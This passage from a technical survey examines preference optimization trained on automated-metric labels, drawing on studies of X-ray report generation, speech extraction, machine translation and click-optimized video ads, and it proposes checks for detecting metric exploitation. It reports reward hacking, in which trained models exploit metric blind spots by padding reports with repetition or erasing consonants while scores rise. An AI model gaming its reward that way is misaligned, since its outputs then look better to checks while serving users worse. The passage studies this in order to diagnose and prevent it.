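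He, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Ultra-DPO*, repeated the test with a newer model, Qwen2.5-7B, and a newer judge, GPT-5.2. They trained on HH-RLHF, a collection of about 170,000 human comparisons of dialogues. As the KL divergence increased, DPO became better at predicting human choices on held-out pairs, while its win rate against the starting model peaked and then fell. With careful tuning, however, the win rate fell very little. In the run they used to compare costs, it peaked at 84.7% and ended at 84.4%.

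A large KL divergence isn't always harmful. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) tested a version of DPO that reweights stored examples to account for changes in the model during training. In one comparison of settings on summaries, the one with the largest KL divergence also had the highest win rate, about 92% as measured by a gold reward model, so how a model changes evidently matters as well as how much.

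The best stopping point also depends on the task. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, found that performance on different tasks peaked at different amounts of preference data, and that training past the peak made it worse. Developers who train one model for many tasks therefore can't stop at each task's best point.

### Order and scores on fresh samples

He and colleagues also came close to directly comparing training on rankings with training on scores. They trained a reward model on human choices and used it to score new samples from the model being trained. The online versions of DPO, IPO and SimPO (a related method with no reference model) used only which of two samples scored higher, while four reinforcement learning methods, including GRPO, used the scores themselves.

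The two groups did about equally well against the starting model:

| Information used in training | HH-RLHF win rate (%) | AlpacaEval win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Order only (three methods) | 81.2–83.4 | 68.9–74.8 |
| Scores (four methods) | 80.9–84.6 | 69.2–74.2 |

He and colleagues then varied the strength of the KL penalty and plotted quality against KL divergence. The curves for the two groups nearly coincided, both for reward scores and for how often the models' implicit rewards agreed with held-out human choices. At high enough KL divergence, this agreement fell below 50% in both groups.

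This comparison is stronger evidence than one between ordinary DPO and reinforcement learning, because both groups used fresh samples and the same reward model. It suggests that discarding score magnitude neither prevented overoptimization nor made it noticeably worse. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since the loss functions differ and several of the score-based methods drew four samples per prompt instead of two. It also provides little evidence about metrics with extreme scores, where ranking should help most.

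### X-ray reports ranked by two metrics

In *CheXalign*, Hein, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models that write chest X-ray reports. Having radiologists label data on this scale was too expensive, but public datasets already contain reports they wrote in their normal work. Hein and colleagues sampled four reports per case and scored them against the radiologist's report with two metrics. GREEN uses a language model specialized in judging radiology reports, while BERTScore is a general measure of text similarity.

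For each metric, the preference pairs consisted of the best report and the worst. The main model, CheXagent, has 8 billion parameters and was trained on pairs from 80,000 cases. On average, the chosen reports were longer than the rejected ones by 6.9% under GREEN and 5.8% under BERTScore.

Training on GREEN's labels could greatly amplify this difference. Hein and colleagues first selected the settings with the highest GREEN scores on validation data. With DPO, the selected model's reports averaged 140 words, compared with 56 before training and 58 for the radiologists. Most of the extra text repeated earlier statements, verbatim or reworded.

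To discourage this, they defined a length-controlled score:

length-controlled GREEN = GREEN / max(V, 1)

V is the number of words in the generated report divided by the number in the radiologist's report. A report with a GREEN score of 0.40 keeps that score if it is no longer than the radiologist's, but its score drops to 0.20 if it is twice as long.

The new score was used only to select settings, and the preference labels stayed the same. The table gives report lengths as multiples of the original length, along with results on CheXbert, a separate metric. CheXbert checks whether two reports agree on 14 categories, such as fracture and pneumonia. The starting model scored 47.9.

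| Method | Length, selected by GREEN | Length, selected by length-controlled GREEN | CheXbert, GREEN labels | CheXbert, BERTScore labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2.51 | 1.23 | 51.4 | 53.7 |
| DPO with length penalty | 2.00 | 0.96 | 48.1 | 53.0 |
| IPO | 1.80 | 1.04 | 49.3 | 53.8 |
| KTO | 1.28 | 1.00 | 51.7 | 54.6 |
| ORPO | 1.13 | 1.13 | 51.5 | 53.1 |

The length penalty gives less weight to pairs in which the chosen report is longer. ORPO adds a preference term to ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen reports and uses no reference model.

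Selecting settings by the length-controlled score cut DPO's average report length from 140 words to 69. The labels were the same in both cases, so they didn't make such long reports inevitable. Beta, the only DPO setting that varied, determined how far the model followed the bias toward length.

Every method scored higher on CheXbert with BERTScore's labels than with GREEN's, although GREEN is the specialized metric. On GREEN itself, models trained on GREEN's labels scored 0.320 to 0.328, compared with 0.283 to 0.304 for those trained on BERTScore's. Hein and colleagues suggest that overoptimization of GREEN may explain the conflict. Label quality explains little of it, since the chosen reports scored higher than the rejected ones on CheXbert's measures by similar margins, about 18 points on average with GREEN and 20 with BERTScore.

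Even so, all the GREEN-trained models in the table beat the starting model on CheXbert, though by less than they might have, and DPO with a length penalty gained only 0.2 points. The CheXbert results cover the models selected by the length-controlled score, not the one that wrote 140-word reports. The experiment therefore shows that DPO can exploit length, but not whether the reports became less accurate in the worst cases.

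For a second model, CheXagent-2, the chosen reports were 19.3% longer than the rejected ones under GREEN, a much larger difference than CheXagent's. Yet the model selected by GREEN wrote reports only 1.30 times the original length, so the length difference in the training pairs poorly predicted how much training would lengthen the reports. The starting model's reports averaged 47 words, and the added length brought them closer to the radiologists' average.

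With CheXagent-2, training on GREEN's labels gave a CheXbert score of 56.4, compared with 55.0 for BERTScore's labels and 55.1 for the starting model. The confidence intervals overlap, so the reversal may be due to chance. A radiologist also reviewed 18 reports on three cases and found fewer errors when models were trained on GREEN's labels than on BERTScore's. Some of these reports still contained repetitions, including some from models trained on BERTScore's labels. Three cases are too few to settle which metric is better.

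All these methods discarded the scores, so the results can't show how keeping them would have changed the reports. The average gap between chosen and rejected reports was 0.37 for GREEN and 0.05 for BERTScore, but DPO gave both kinds of pair the same starting weight. A loss that used the scores would have reduced the pressure toward length if longer reports usually won by narrow gaps, and increased it if they usually won by wide ones.

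### Speech ranked by three metrics

In *Breaking the Quality-Intelligibility Trade-off in Streaming Target Speaker Extraction*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept the candidate outputs the same and changed only the metric. Their model uses a short sample of one person's voice to extract that voice from a recording of two people talking. It runs live, so it can't use audio that comes later.

For each recording, Peng and colleagues sampled 16 candidates and ranked them separately by three metrics. DNSMOS predicts how good the audio sounds to listeners. Word error rate measures the mistakes a speech recognizer makes when transcribing the output. WavLM similarity uses a network's internal representations of speech to compare the output with a clean recording of the speaker. For each metric, they paired the best and worst candidates and trained on those pairs with DPO at five values of beta.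 They evaluated three checkpoints per run, for a total of 45 results.

Every run started from an improved version of an earlier model called StarTSE. The improvement had already reduced the word error rate from 0.138 to 0.129, and the improved model's DNSMOS score was 3.12. Ranking by DNSMOS gave these results at the three checkpoints:

| Beta | DNSMOS | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.19, 2.92, 2.69 | 0.16, 0.39, 0.53 |
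| 0.3 | 2.92, 1.69, 1.42 | 0.38, 0.72, 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 3.23, 2.15, 1.65 | 0.18, 0.60, 0.74 |
| 0.7 | 3.24, 3.09, 3.05 | 0.17, 0.42, 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 3.26, 3.24, 3.22 | 0.16, 0.22, 0.32 |

At the first checkpoint, DNSMOS had risen for every beta except 0.3, but word errors had also increased. Further training made both measures worse for every beta. The size of the decline didn't consistently rise or fall with beta, since 0.1 ended with better results than 0.3 or 0.5. These figures come from the paper's full results because the main text and summary table disagree about the word error rate of the best-sounding model.

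Peng and colleagues examined one output and found that the model had weakened low frequencies and erased the short bursts that distinguish many consonants. DNSMOS doesn't measure intelligibility. They argue that it wrongly scores these sounds as distortion, so training on its labels leads the model to remove them.

Ranking by word error rate did not reduce word errors. The best of its 15 results was 0.131, slightly worse than the 0.129 before training. For every beta, though, the rate was lower at the last checkpoint than at the first. With a beta of 0.5 it fell from 0.146 to 0.131, so longer training might have produced an improvement. Peng and colleagues think transcription errors alone are too narrow a signal. Ties may also have contributed. One mistake in a ten-word sentence changes the rate by 0.1, so several of the 16 candidates probably had the same lowest rate, which would make the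 choice among them arbitrary.

Ranking by WavLM similarity did reduce word errors, but the evidence is weak. Only one of the 15 results was clearly better than 0.129, a rate of 0.123 at the first checkpoint with a beta of 0.9. Peng and colleagues present this as their main result and don't state that they selected it on separate data. The best of 15 noisy results tends to look better than it is, so the true improvement is probably smaller.

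The improvement also didn't last. With a beta of 0.9, the word error rate rose to 0.129 at the second checkpoint and 0.138 at the third, and it rose with further training for every other beta too. WavLM similarity barely changed between the first and last checkpoints, from 0.9652 to 0.9651. WavLM was a much safer metric than DNSMOS in these experiments, but its scores didn't reflect that words were becoming harder to recognize.

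All three sets of runs used the same candidates and training method, so the differences between them must come from how the metrics ordered the candidates. The ordering alone was enough to pass DNSMOS's blind spot on to the model. None of the runs used the size of the score gaps, so this experiment can't show whether including it would have helped or hurt.

### When the training metric falls too

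The DNSMOS runs show two kinds of failure, exploitation and collapse. In exploitation, the metric rises while quality falls. For example, with a beta of 0.9, DNSMOS stayed above its starting value at every checkpoint while the word error rate more than doubled.

In collapse, the metric falls along with quality. With a beta of 0.3, DNSMOS dropped from 3.12 to 1.42 and the word error rate reached 0.81. Both scores were worse than those of the unprocessed recording of both speakers, which had a DNSMOS of 2.65 and a word error rate of 0.58. With betas of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.7, exploitation appeared at the first checkpoint, and DNSMOS had fallen below its starting value by the second.

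Peng and colleagues also describe the severe failures at low beta as reward hacking. That explanation fits exploitation, because DNSMOS gave higher scores to speech without clear consonants, but it doesn't explain collapse, because DNSMOS would score the collapsed model's outputs lower than the starting model's.

The collapse probably comes from training on a fixed set of pairs. The DNSMOS scores used to make the pairs were computed before training began, so they don't cover the outputs the model later learned to produce. DPO can widen the margins on the stored pairs while moving probability to other outputs, as the three-output examples showed. Peng and colleagues could test this explanation by checking whether the margins kept growing while the DNSMOS scores of fresh outputs fell.

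He and colleagues found a milder version of this mismatch. At several points during training, they had the model write two answers to each of 1,000 prompts and checked whether the implicit reward and GPT-5.2 preferred the same one. Agreement fell from 60.3% early in training to 54.6% at the end, even though DPO's accuracy on held-out human comparisons improved.

People supplied the labels for the Reddit summaries, and GPT-4's judgments stand in for theirs. If GPT-4 is a reasonable substitute, the models became worse by roughly the same standard that the labels recorded. That decline is closer to collapse than to exploitation, so a better metric might not have prevented it. The repetitive X-ray reports are a clearer case of exploitation, because GREEN kept rewarding them.

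Experiments that use DNSMOS scores directly help separate the effects of ranking from those of fixed data. In *FlowSE-GRPO* (2026), reinforcement learning on DNSMOS alone raised a speech-enhancement model's score from about 3.36 to a plateau of about 3.59, but the paper reports reward hacking. *Post-Training Speech Enhancement Language Models with Perceptual Rewards* (2026) used a similar method and included a listening test. Listeners preferred the model trained only on DNSMOS to the starting model in 37% of comparisons. When the reward combined DNSMOS, UTMOS and word error rate, they preferred the trained model in 71%.

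A model can therefore learn to exploit DNSMOS whether it trains on the scores or only on their order. The FlowSE-GRPO run didn't collapse, but it used a different model and task from Peng and colleagues' runs, and it trained on fresh samples as well as scores. The fresh samples are more likely than the scores to have prevented collapse, because the metric can penalize bad new outputs as soon as they appear, even if training uses only their order.

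Collapse and exploitation call for different remedies. A higher beta, earlier stopping or newly labeled samples can reduce the risk of collapse. To prevent exploitation, developers need a metric that detects the damage, or a second metric that covers what the first misses. If they keep labeling new samples with DNSMOS alone, the model may avoid collapse but continue to erase consonants.

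## Why training curves and test scores can miss the damage

Peng and colleagues detected a collapse in speech quality by generating new speech at three checkpoints of every run and scoring it with several metrics. Ordinary DPO training doesn't include this step. Its logs can look normal while the model's outputs get worse, and a final test can also miss the decline if it relies on the same metric used to rank the training data.

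### What the logs leave out

In reinforcement learning, the model writes new outputs at every step, and the training program must score them before updating the model. The log therefore contains the average proxy reward of the current model's outputs, usually alongside an estimate of the KL divergence. The reward curve doesn't measure true quality, and it can keep rising while the model exploits the metric. But developers can easily see a fall in proxy reward, and they can read the new outputs if a rise looks suspicious.

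Offline DPO generates no text during training. For each stored pair, the program computes the probabilities of the chosen and rejected outputs under the trained model and the reference model. The loss, margin and accuracy (the share of pairs with a positive margin) all come from these four numbers. If every pair's margin rises from 2 to 5, the loss falls from 0.13 to 0.007 and accuracy stays at 100%, whether the model now writes better answers or repeats one phrase.

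Logging the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected outputs separately helps a little, because it shows whether both are becoming less probable, but it doesn't show what the model writes instead. Developers often hold some pairs back for validation, which can show that the model has memorized its training pairs. But the validation outputs are just as old as the training outputs, and their labels come from the same metric. In the experiments with Reddit summaries, accuracy on held-out pairs was a poor guide to the win rate.

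Measurements on stored outputs may miss changes in how well a model generates its own. In *AlignDPO*, Zhou, Turbitt and colleagues (2026) trained a model that reads text aloud. In a case study, they fed recorded speech through the model and examined the attention maps that link sounds to words. The maps before and after DPO were almost identical, with a correlation above 0.999. Yet when the models generated speech themselves, the word error rate fell from 0.142 before DPO to 0.070 after it. Comparing the maps missed an improvement in this case, but it could miss a decline in the same way. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless chose their checkpoints by validation loss.

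### Circular evaluation

Sampling new outputs solves only part of the problem, because someone still has to judge them. Evaluation is circular when researchers use the same metric to rank the training data, choose the checkpoint and report the result.

Each use of the metric can inflate the result. Training on its rankings teaches the model to produce whatever the metric overrates. Picking the highest-scoring checkpoint then favors the one that exploits the metric most, or one that scored well by chance. If ten checkpoints are equally good and their average scores have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the highest scorer will appear about 0.8 points better than it is, on average. Reporting that score counts both exploitation and luck as improvement.

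A second metric helps only if its errors are different from those of the training metric. Suppose training lowers true quality by 1 point, but an error shared by both metrics inflates their scores by 2 points, and an error found only in the training metric inflates its score by another 3. The training metric rises by 4 points and the second metric by 1. A developer who checks both sees improvement, although the model has become worse.

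Metrics that learn from the same human ratings are likely to share errors. COMET, for example, learned to predict ratings from past evaluations at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, by minimizing the squared difference between its scores and the human ones (*Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation*, 2026). A second network trained on these ratings will pick up the same raters' habits and the same gaps in the data. If the rated translations rarely contained a certain kind of mistake, both networks have few examples from which to learn to penalize it.

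### Contrastive preference optimization

In translation, researchers have reported both circular results and human checks on them. In *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) set out to improve ALMA, a translation model with 13 billion parameters. They used about 2,000 sentences for each of ten directions, to and from English for five languages. Each sentence had three translations, one each from a person, GPT-4 and ALMA. Two learned metrics, KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, scored the translations without a reference translation. The translation with the highest average score became the chosen output, and the one with the lowest became the rejected output.

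Their method, CPO, removes the reference model from the DPO loss and adds ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen translation. They then reported results mainly on the metrics that had ranked the pairs, along with a smaller relative of KIWI-XXL. The table also includes BLEU and BLEURT, which had no part in the ranking:

| Metric | From English, before and after | Into English, before and after |
|---|---|---|
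| KIWI-XXL | 82.66, 85.74 | 81.50, 82.43 |
| XCOMET | 92.76, 94.05 | 86.74, 89.11 |
| BLEURT | 75.02, 76.04 | 73.96, 74.79 |
| BLEU | 31.87, 27.03 | 35.82, 35.45 |

Xu and colleagues asked whether the translations were better or "just metric-preferred". They rebuilt the pairs with one metric at a time, and scores on both metrics still improved. For translation from English, pairs ranked by KIWI-XXL alone raised XCOMET to 93.97, almost as high as the 94.09 from XCOMET's own pairs. But both metrics belong to the COMET family and may overrate the same things, so Xu and colleagues added BLEURT, which comes from outside the family.

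They also pointed out that DPO and ordinary fine-tuning on the same data had slightly lowered the metric scores for translation from English. If those methods couldn't raise a score by exploiting the metric's bias, they argued, CPO probably couldn't either. This is weak evidence, since CPO combines two training signals and changed the model much more than those methods did.

The human evaluation is more convincing. Four bilingual speakers each rated English translations of 100 Chinese sentences from 0 to 6, without knowing which model had produced them. The average rating rose from 4.86 to 5.16. The published win rates count ties as wins for both sides. Without counting ties as wins, the CPO model won 37.5% of comparisons and lost 22.2%.

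These ratings are evidence that translation from Chinese into English really improved. They don't cover translation from English, where BLEU fell by an average of 4.8 points, compared with 0.4 for translation into English. Xu and colleagues consider BLEU outdated for strong models, which can word a good translation in many ways. That may explain the fall, but human ratings were most needed for translation from English, because the metrics disagreed there.

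They also used a published table that converts score differences into expected agreement with human judgments. For English to Czech, KIWI-XXL rose by 2.8 points, which corresponds to at least 90% confidence that people would prefer the new model. BLEU fell by 6.1 points, which corresponds to at least 85% confidence that they would prefer the old one. At least one of these conversions must be badly wrong for this model.

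Gisserot-Boukhlef, Rei and colleagues (2024), in *Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?*, repeated the experiment and varied the candidates. With pairs ranked by XCOMET alone, translation from English again improved on both learned metrics. But chrF, which measures how much a translation's short character sequences overlap with those of a reference, fell from 49.49 to 47.69. When they left the human translations out of the candidates, chrF rose to 50.67 instead, and XCOMET still improved. When they trained only on ALMA's own candidates, chrF fell only slightly, to 49.02. So the disagreement between metrics depended heavily on where the candidates came from. Without human ratings of the results, the experiment can't show which metric was right.

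One of their runs also shows that developers can't assume the training metric will rise. They ranked candidates by chrF, so the human translation always won because it was also the reference. Training on these pairs lowered chrF from 49.49 to 42.50 for translation from English.

### Metric interference

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, use the term "metric interference" for tuning and evaluating a model with the same or related metrics. They distinguish direct interference, in which a metric selects among outputs when the model is in use, from indirect interference, in which the metric influences training. They studied one case of each kind, but didn't test preference optimization, which is indirect.

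To test indirect interference, researchers trained a small model on 80,000 translations selected from 10 million, either at random or by one of three learned metrics. On English to Chinese, every metric gave its highest score to the model trained on data selected by that same metric. Most metrics scored models trained on filtered data above those trained on random data, so the improvement was probably real, but the scores couldn't be used to determine which filter was best.

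For direct interference, they sampled 20 translations per sentence and used a metric to select the one that agreed best with the others. The results for English to German were:

| Selected by | COMET | BLEURT | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No metric | 84.90 | 71.87 | 68.19 | 42.61 |
| COMET | 86.21 | 72.86 | 66.94 | 39.99 |
| BLEURT | 85.20 | 74.26 | 66.44 | 39.29 |

Selecting by either learned metric, COMET or BLEURT, raised both learned metrics and lowered both overlap metrics. A higher BLEURT score would therefore appear to confirm an improvement from selecting by COMET. But on English to Chinese, selecting by one slightly lowered the other, so they share only some of their errors.

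Averages hid much of the distortion. When Pombal and colleagues compared a large model with a small one without selecting translations by any metric, COMET and chrF agreed on the direction of change for more than 70% of English-to-Chinese translations. When they used COMET for selection, agreement fell to about 63%, and in about a third of cases COMET rose while chrF fell. A similar distortion appeared in WMT's 2024 evaluation, where a system that used COMET to select its translations ranked first in all 11 language pairs on automatic metrics, but human evaluators didn't confirm this ranking.

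These results make the BLEURT check on CPO less reassuring, but they don't invalidate it. On ordinary translations, BLEURT's rank correlation was 0.75 with COMET but only 0.47 with CometKiwi and 0.36 with the reference-free version of XCOMET. The last two are smaller versions of the metrics that ranked the CPO pairs. Correlation is also an imperfect test of independence, since two accurate metrics will correlate because both track quality. Developers need human ratings of the same outputs to check whether the two metrics make the same mistakes.

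Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MintAdjust. It trains a standard prediction model to predict COMET's score from four other metrics, using translations from a system that COMET did not influence. For the affected system, this prediction replaces the actual COMET score. If COMET rates a translation far higher than expected from the other metrics, the correction removes most of the excess.

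MintAdjust improved only slightly on uncorrected COMET. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with human rankings of systems, MintAdjust scored 0.8278 and COMET 0.8277. In comparisons with only the strongest systems, the scores were 0.685 and 0.678. Replacing COMET with another learned metric gave slightly worse results than keeping it, and replacing it with chrF gave much worse ones. A later version of MintAdjust that used only reference-based metrics reached 0.866, but this was the best of 18 versions. The correction can't remove an error that all the metrics share.

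WMT's organizers rely on people for the final ranking. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned that their automatic ranking might favor systems that use metrics to select translations, and said that human evaluation would replace it. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi (2025) reports that professional annotators carried out the official evaluation.

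### Separating the judge from the training metric

Smaller projects can combine several partial checks. *Cross-Preference Learning for Sentence-Level and Context-Aware Machine Translation* relied on COMET, so it added a GPT judge, human ratings, metrics for coherence across sentences, and manual checks of preference pairs.

A language model judge's score can also stop being an independent measure of quality when the judge selects the outputs. Pombal and colleagues used one such judge, Prometheus 2, to select Chinese-to-English translations. The Prometheus 2 score rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while the COMET score fell from 81.58 to 80.78.

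Separate judges are at least as necessary in audio. Broukhim, Shen and colleagues (2025) screened about 500 papers for *Preference-Based Learning in Audio Applications* and found 30 that applied preference learning to audio. They report that common metrics match listeners' judgments in some settings but not in others. For example, word error rate can improve while speech becomes less natural. They describe reward hacking as a particularly serious problem and KL penalties as the most common remedy, but a KL penalty doesn't measure whether quality has fallen. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) reports that preference training is increasingly common in music, although the usual automatic metric correlates only weakly with listeners' preferences.

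Zhou and colleagues more carefully separated building the preference pairs from testing the trained models. To build the pairs, they ranked 20 to 30 spoken versions of each text by word errors, similarity to the speaker's voice and how well the sounds lined up with the text. To test the models, they used a different speech network to detect hallucination, meaning skipped, repeated or invented words. It flagged 29.8% of clips before training, 15.0% after DPO and 11.3% after DPO with an added term that encourages the model to follow the text in order.

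Zhou and colleagues also tested the detector against human labels on 160 clips. It caught about 95% of real hallucinations, but only about half of the clips it flagged contained one. The human labels gave the same ranking of models, with hallucinations in 24, 10 and 5 of 53 clips. On a harder set of texts, the detector flagged about 67% of clips and no longer distinguished the models, so they relied on word errors and severe hallucinations for that set.

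Fifteen listeners then compared clips without hallucinations and found the final model more natural than the DPO model, by 46.0% to 33.6%. Word error rate and voice similarity were used both to rank the preference pairs and to report results, so the evaluation wasn't fully separate from the ranking. But the main conclusion doesn't depend on these two metrics.

### A check at several checkpoints

A developer can detect many of these problems with a modest amount of sampling:

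1. Before training, store the metric scores and the score gap with every pair, along with the version of the metric.
2. Set aside about 400 prompts. Save the starting model and about ten checkpoints, and have each one answer all the prompts with the same sampling settings.
3. Score the new outputs with the training metric and an independent judge. Record simple features such as length, repetition and language.
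4. Estimate the KL divergence from the new outputs. Stored outputs won't do, because the trained model may no longer produce them.
5. Plot every measure against the KL divergence. Training steps are a poor basis for comparison because a run with a low beta can move much further in the same number of steps.

Sampling 400 outputs from each of ten checkpoints gives 4,000 outputs, about 1.3% of the 300,000 candidates scored to build a dataset. With 400 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, so this check can detect a large decline but not a very small one.

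The combination of curves helps identify the failure:

| Pattern as KL divergence grows | Likely failure |
|---|---|
| Training metric rises, independent judge falls | Exploitation of the metric |
| Training metric and independent judge both fall | Collapse |
| Margins on stored pairs grow, training metric falls on new outputs | Probability moving to outputs outside the data |
| Training metric and length rise, independent judge stays flat | Exploitation of a length bias |

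Peng and colleagues' falling DNSMOS scores fit the second pattern, and the repetitive X-ray reports fit the last. A rise in length doesn't prove exploitation, since better answers are sometimes longer. Comparing old and new outputs of similar length can help distinguish exploitation from real improvement.

Developers should also plot the change in the training metric against the change in the judge's score for each output. If a cluster of outputs improved on the metric but not on the judge's score, those are good ones to read first. This plot would have revealed the third of translations on which COMET and chrF disagreed, even if the averages had looked acceptable.

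If the judge's scores determine which checkpoint to keep, that judge is no longer independent. A different judge should then evaluate the final result, preferably people who compare a random sample of outputs from the chosen checkpoint and the starting model. This test also needs new prompts, because reusing the same 400 would favor the chosen checkpoint.

Developers can also group the training and held-out pairs by their stored score gaps and plot the accuracy of the implicit reward in each group. If accuracy on near-ties is close to 100% in training but 50% on held-out pairs, the model has memorized metric noise. If accuracy is high on both, the model has learned a consistent pattern from differences that may be too small to matter. Developers can then check whether the chosen outputs in those pairs are usually longer or share some other simple feature, which can show whether the pattern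 is a metric bias.

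## Whether the result is alignment to human preference

Developers often describe a model trained with DPO or KTO as aligned to human preferences, even when every label came from a metric. That description combines three claims: the data have the form of comparisons, the labels predict what people would choose, and giving people what they would choose is good for them.

Ranking outputs by an automated metric produces data that are only known to be comparisons, and any ordering rule would do that, including alphabetical order. Developers must ask people about a sample of the same pairs to show that the labels predict people's choices. They need evidence about outcomes, or an argument about how much those choices should count, to show that satisfying them benefits people.

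Metric labels can look more trustworthy than they are because they are consistent. Wills and colleagues show that Bradley-Terry rewards fit a set of preferences exactly only if, for any three outputs A, B and C, the log-odds of preferring A to B and B to C add up to the log-odds of preferring A to C. If 70% of people prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, then 84% must prefer A to C. Real groups often don't fit this pattern, and their preferences can form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. A metric with fixed scores never produces a cycle, but this consistency isn't evidence that people would agree with its ranking.

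### How metrics are linked to people

What "aligned" could mean depends on how the metric's scores relate to people:

| Link to people | Example | What "aligned" could mean | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from human ratings | COMET, UTMOS | People like the raters would score the outputs higher | New ratings of the trained model's outputs |
| Compares outputs with an expert's work | GREEN | Outputs agree with what experts write | Blind review by several experts |
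| Verifies a fact | Unit tests, exact answers | Outputs are correct | Hidden tests that cover what users need |
| Records behavior | Click-through rate | Outputs produce more of the behavior | A live experiment, plus separate evidence of benefit |

The word "preference" fits metrics learned from human ratings best, but the raters answer a specific question about specific outputs. A listener who rates how natural a recording sounds, for example, isn't asked whether it still sounds like the original speaker.

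A reference shows only what one expert wrote, and another might have written something different. Agreement with the reference is therefore weaker evidence of human preference than a review of the new outputs. In *CheXalign*, such a review covered only 18 X-ray reports.

When preferences are made from unit tests, human judgment enters mainly through the choice of tests. If the tests cover the task, "correct" describes the result better than "preferred". A program can pass every test and still be code that programmers would not want to maintain.

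A language model used as a judge doesn't fit neatly into the table. Its connection to people comes from its training data and the instructions in its prompt, so developers have to measure its agreement with people directly.

### Clicks as preferences

*AgenticGen* (Bu, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes video advertisements for TikTok. A model first picks a strategy, such as re-editing old footage or generating new clips, and then writes a plan that video tools carry out. The system made 12 videos for each product and showed them to users at random, bypassing the usual ad ranking so that each video got a similar number of views. The researchers excluded videos with fewer than 1,000 views. They labeled the model output behind the video with the highest click-through rate as chosen and the output behind the one with the lowest as rejected. They collected 50,000 of these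 pairs for each of the two stages and trained on them with DPO.

Users either clicked on a video or didn't, and none had to compare two videos. Each label therefore compares the behavior of different groups of viewers. Chance also affects the labels. If 12 equally appealing videos each had a true click rate of 2% and 1,000 views, the highest and lowest observed click rates would still differ by about 1.4 percentage points on average.

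Bu and colleagues used two reward models to compare the DPO model's videos with the starting model's. The one trained on click data favored the DPO model's videos in 54.18% of comparisons. The other, trained to apply TikTok's quality standards and to catch clickbait and visual defects, favored them in 49.48%, about chance. DPO therefore moved the system toward clicks without a measurable gain in quality.

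They then continued training with GRPO, using the same two reward models:

| Training | Wins on clicks (%) | Wins on quality (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 54.18 | 49.48 |
| GRPO, click reward | 61.04 | 51.74 |
| GRPO, quality reward | 50.78 | 60.24 |
| GRPO, both rewards | 60.52 | 55.86 |

The GRPO figures are partly circular because the reward models also scored the result, but they show that clicks and quality are different targets. The quality model matched human annotators on 69.5% of held-out pairs but the order of click rates on only 53.3%. The 69.5% probably overstates its agreement with people, since the researchers kept only pairs on which all three annotators agreed.

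In a live test, DPO followed by GRPO raised the click-through rate by 2.72% relative to the starting model. Advertiser value, which weights purchases and other conversions by advertisers' bids, rose by 9.61%. The test is good evidence about behavior because it measured real users, but it doesn't show that they were better off. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points out that a person may click on a link without benefiting from it, and that the click may not reflect their values.

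An advertisement can also create the desire that leads to the click. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if alignment means only satisfying expressed preferences, it can't distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that gains compliance by changing what they want. Bu and colleagues usually use the term "business preferences", which describes their labels more accurately than "human preferences" would.

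### The case for calling it alignment

Human labels are imperfect proxies too. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that annotators in RLHF usually judge something narrower than what they would want as users, such as how well a response follows its instructions. If those judgments count as preferences, then comparisons based on a metric that measures the same quality arguably do too.

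A validated metric may also agree with experts more often than hurried raters do. Suppose a single rater matches the experts' considered verdict on 70% of pairs and a metric matches it on 80%. If raters make independent mistakes, the majority vote of three raters would match the experts on 78% of pairs and that of five on 84%, so the metric would be more accurate than three raters but less accurate than five. If a dataset has only one label per pair, though, the fair comparison is with a single rater.

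For some tasks, correctness matters more than taste. A user may like a confidently presented, well-formatted program at first but reject it after it deletes the wrong file. A unit test that catches the error predicts the user's informed choice better than the user's first impression does.

### The case against

Agreement between a metric and people on ordinary outputs may not survive training, because training looks for whatever the metric scores highly. Imagine a metric that agrees with people on everything except one flaw, which it always rewards and people always reject. If 5% of the starting model's outputs have the flaw, it separates the two outputs in 9.5% of random pairs, so the metric and people agree on 90.5%. Training then makes the flaw more common:

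| Trained outputs with the flaw (%) | Agreement on pairs of trained outputs (%) | Agreement on trained against starting outputs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90.5 | 90.5 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 100 | 5 |

Once every output from the trained model has the flaw, the flaw no longer distinguishes one output from another, so the metric and human preferences agree perfectly on those outputs. Developers who check agreement after training therefore need to compare new outputs with outputs from before training.

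The usual training methods also rest on theories about people. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes Bradley-Terry as a random utility model, in which each output has an underlying reward and random noise affects which one a person picks. Gumbel-distributed noise gives the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. A metric with fixed scores has no such noise. KTO is based on prospect theory, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note describes loss aversion and similar human biases better than standard rational choice theory does. A word-overlap score is computed without these biases.

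Developers can reply that a loss function may work well even if the theory behind it doesn't apply. Wills and colleagues treat DPO as ordinary classification, which requires no theory of human choice. Using a standard result, they show that the model's preference accuracy falls short of the best possible by at most √(2 × excess loss), where excess loss is the loss above its lowest possible value. For example, an excess loss of 0.02 guarantees accuracy within 20 percentage points of the best. The guarantee also covers labels from a metric, but accuracy then means agreement with the metric. It therefore helps justify the training method, but not the claim that the result is alignment to human preference.

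### What a model could be aligned with

Much alignment research leaves its target vague. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers, found that most of them don't define values and rely heavily on "preferences" as a substitute. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, separates six possible targets and raises a problem with each:

| Target | What the AI does | Problem |
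|---|---|---|
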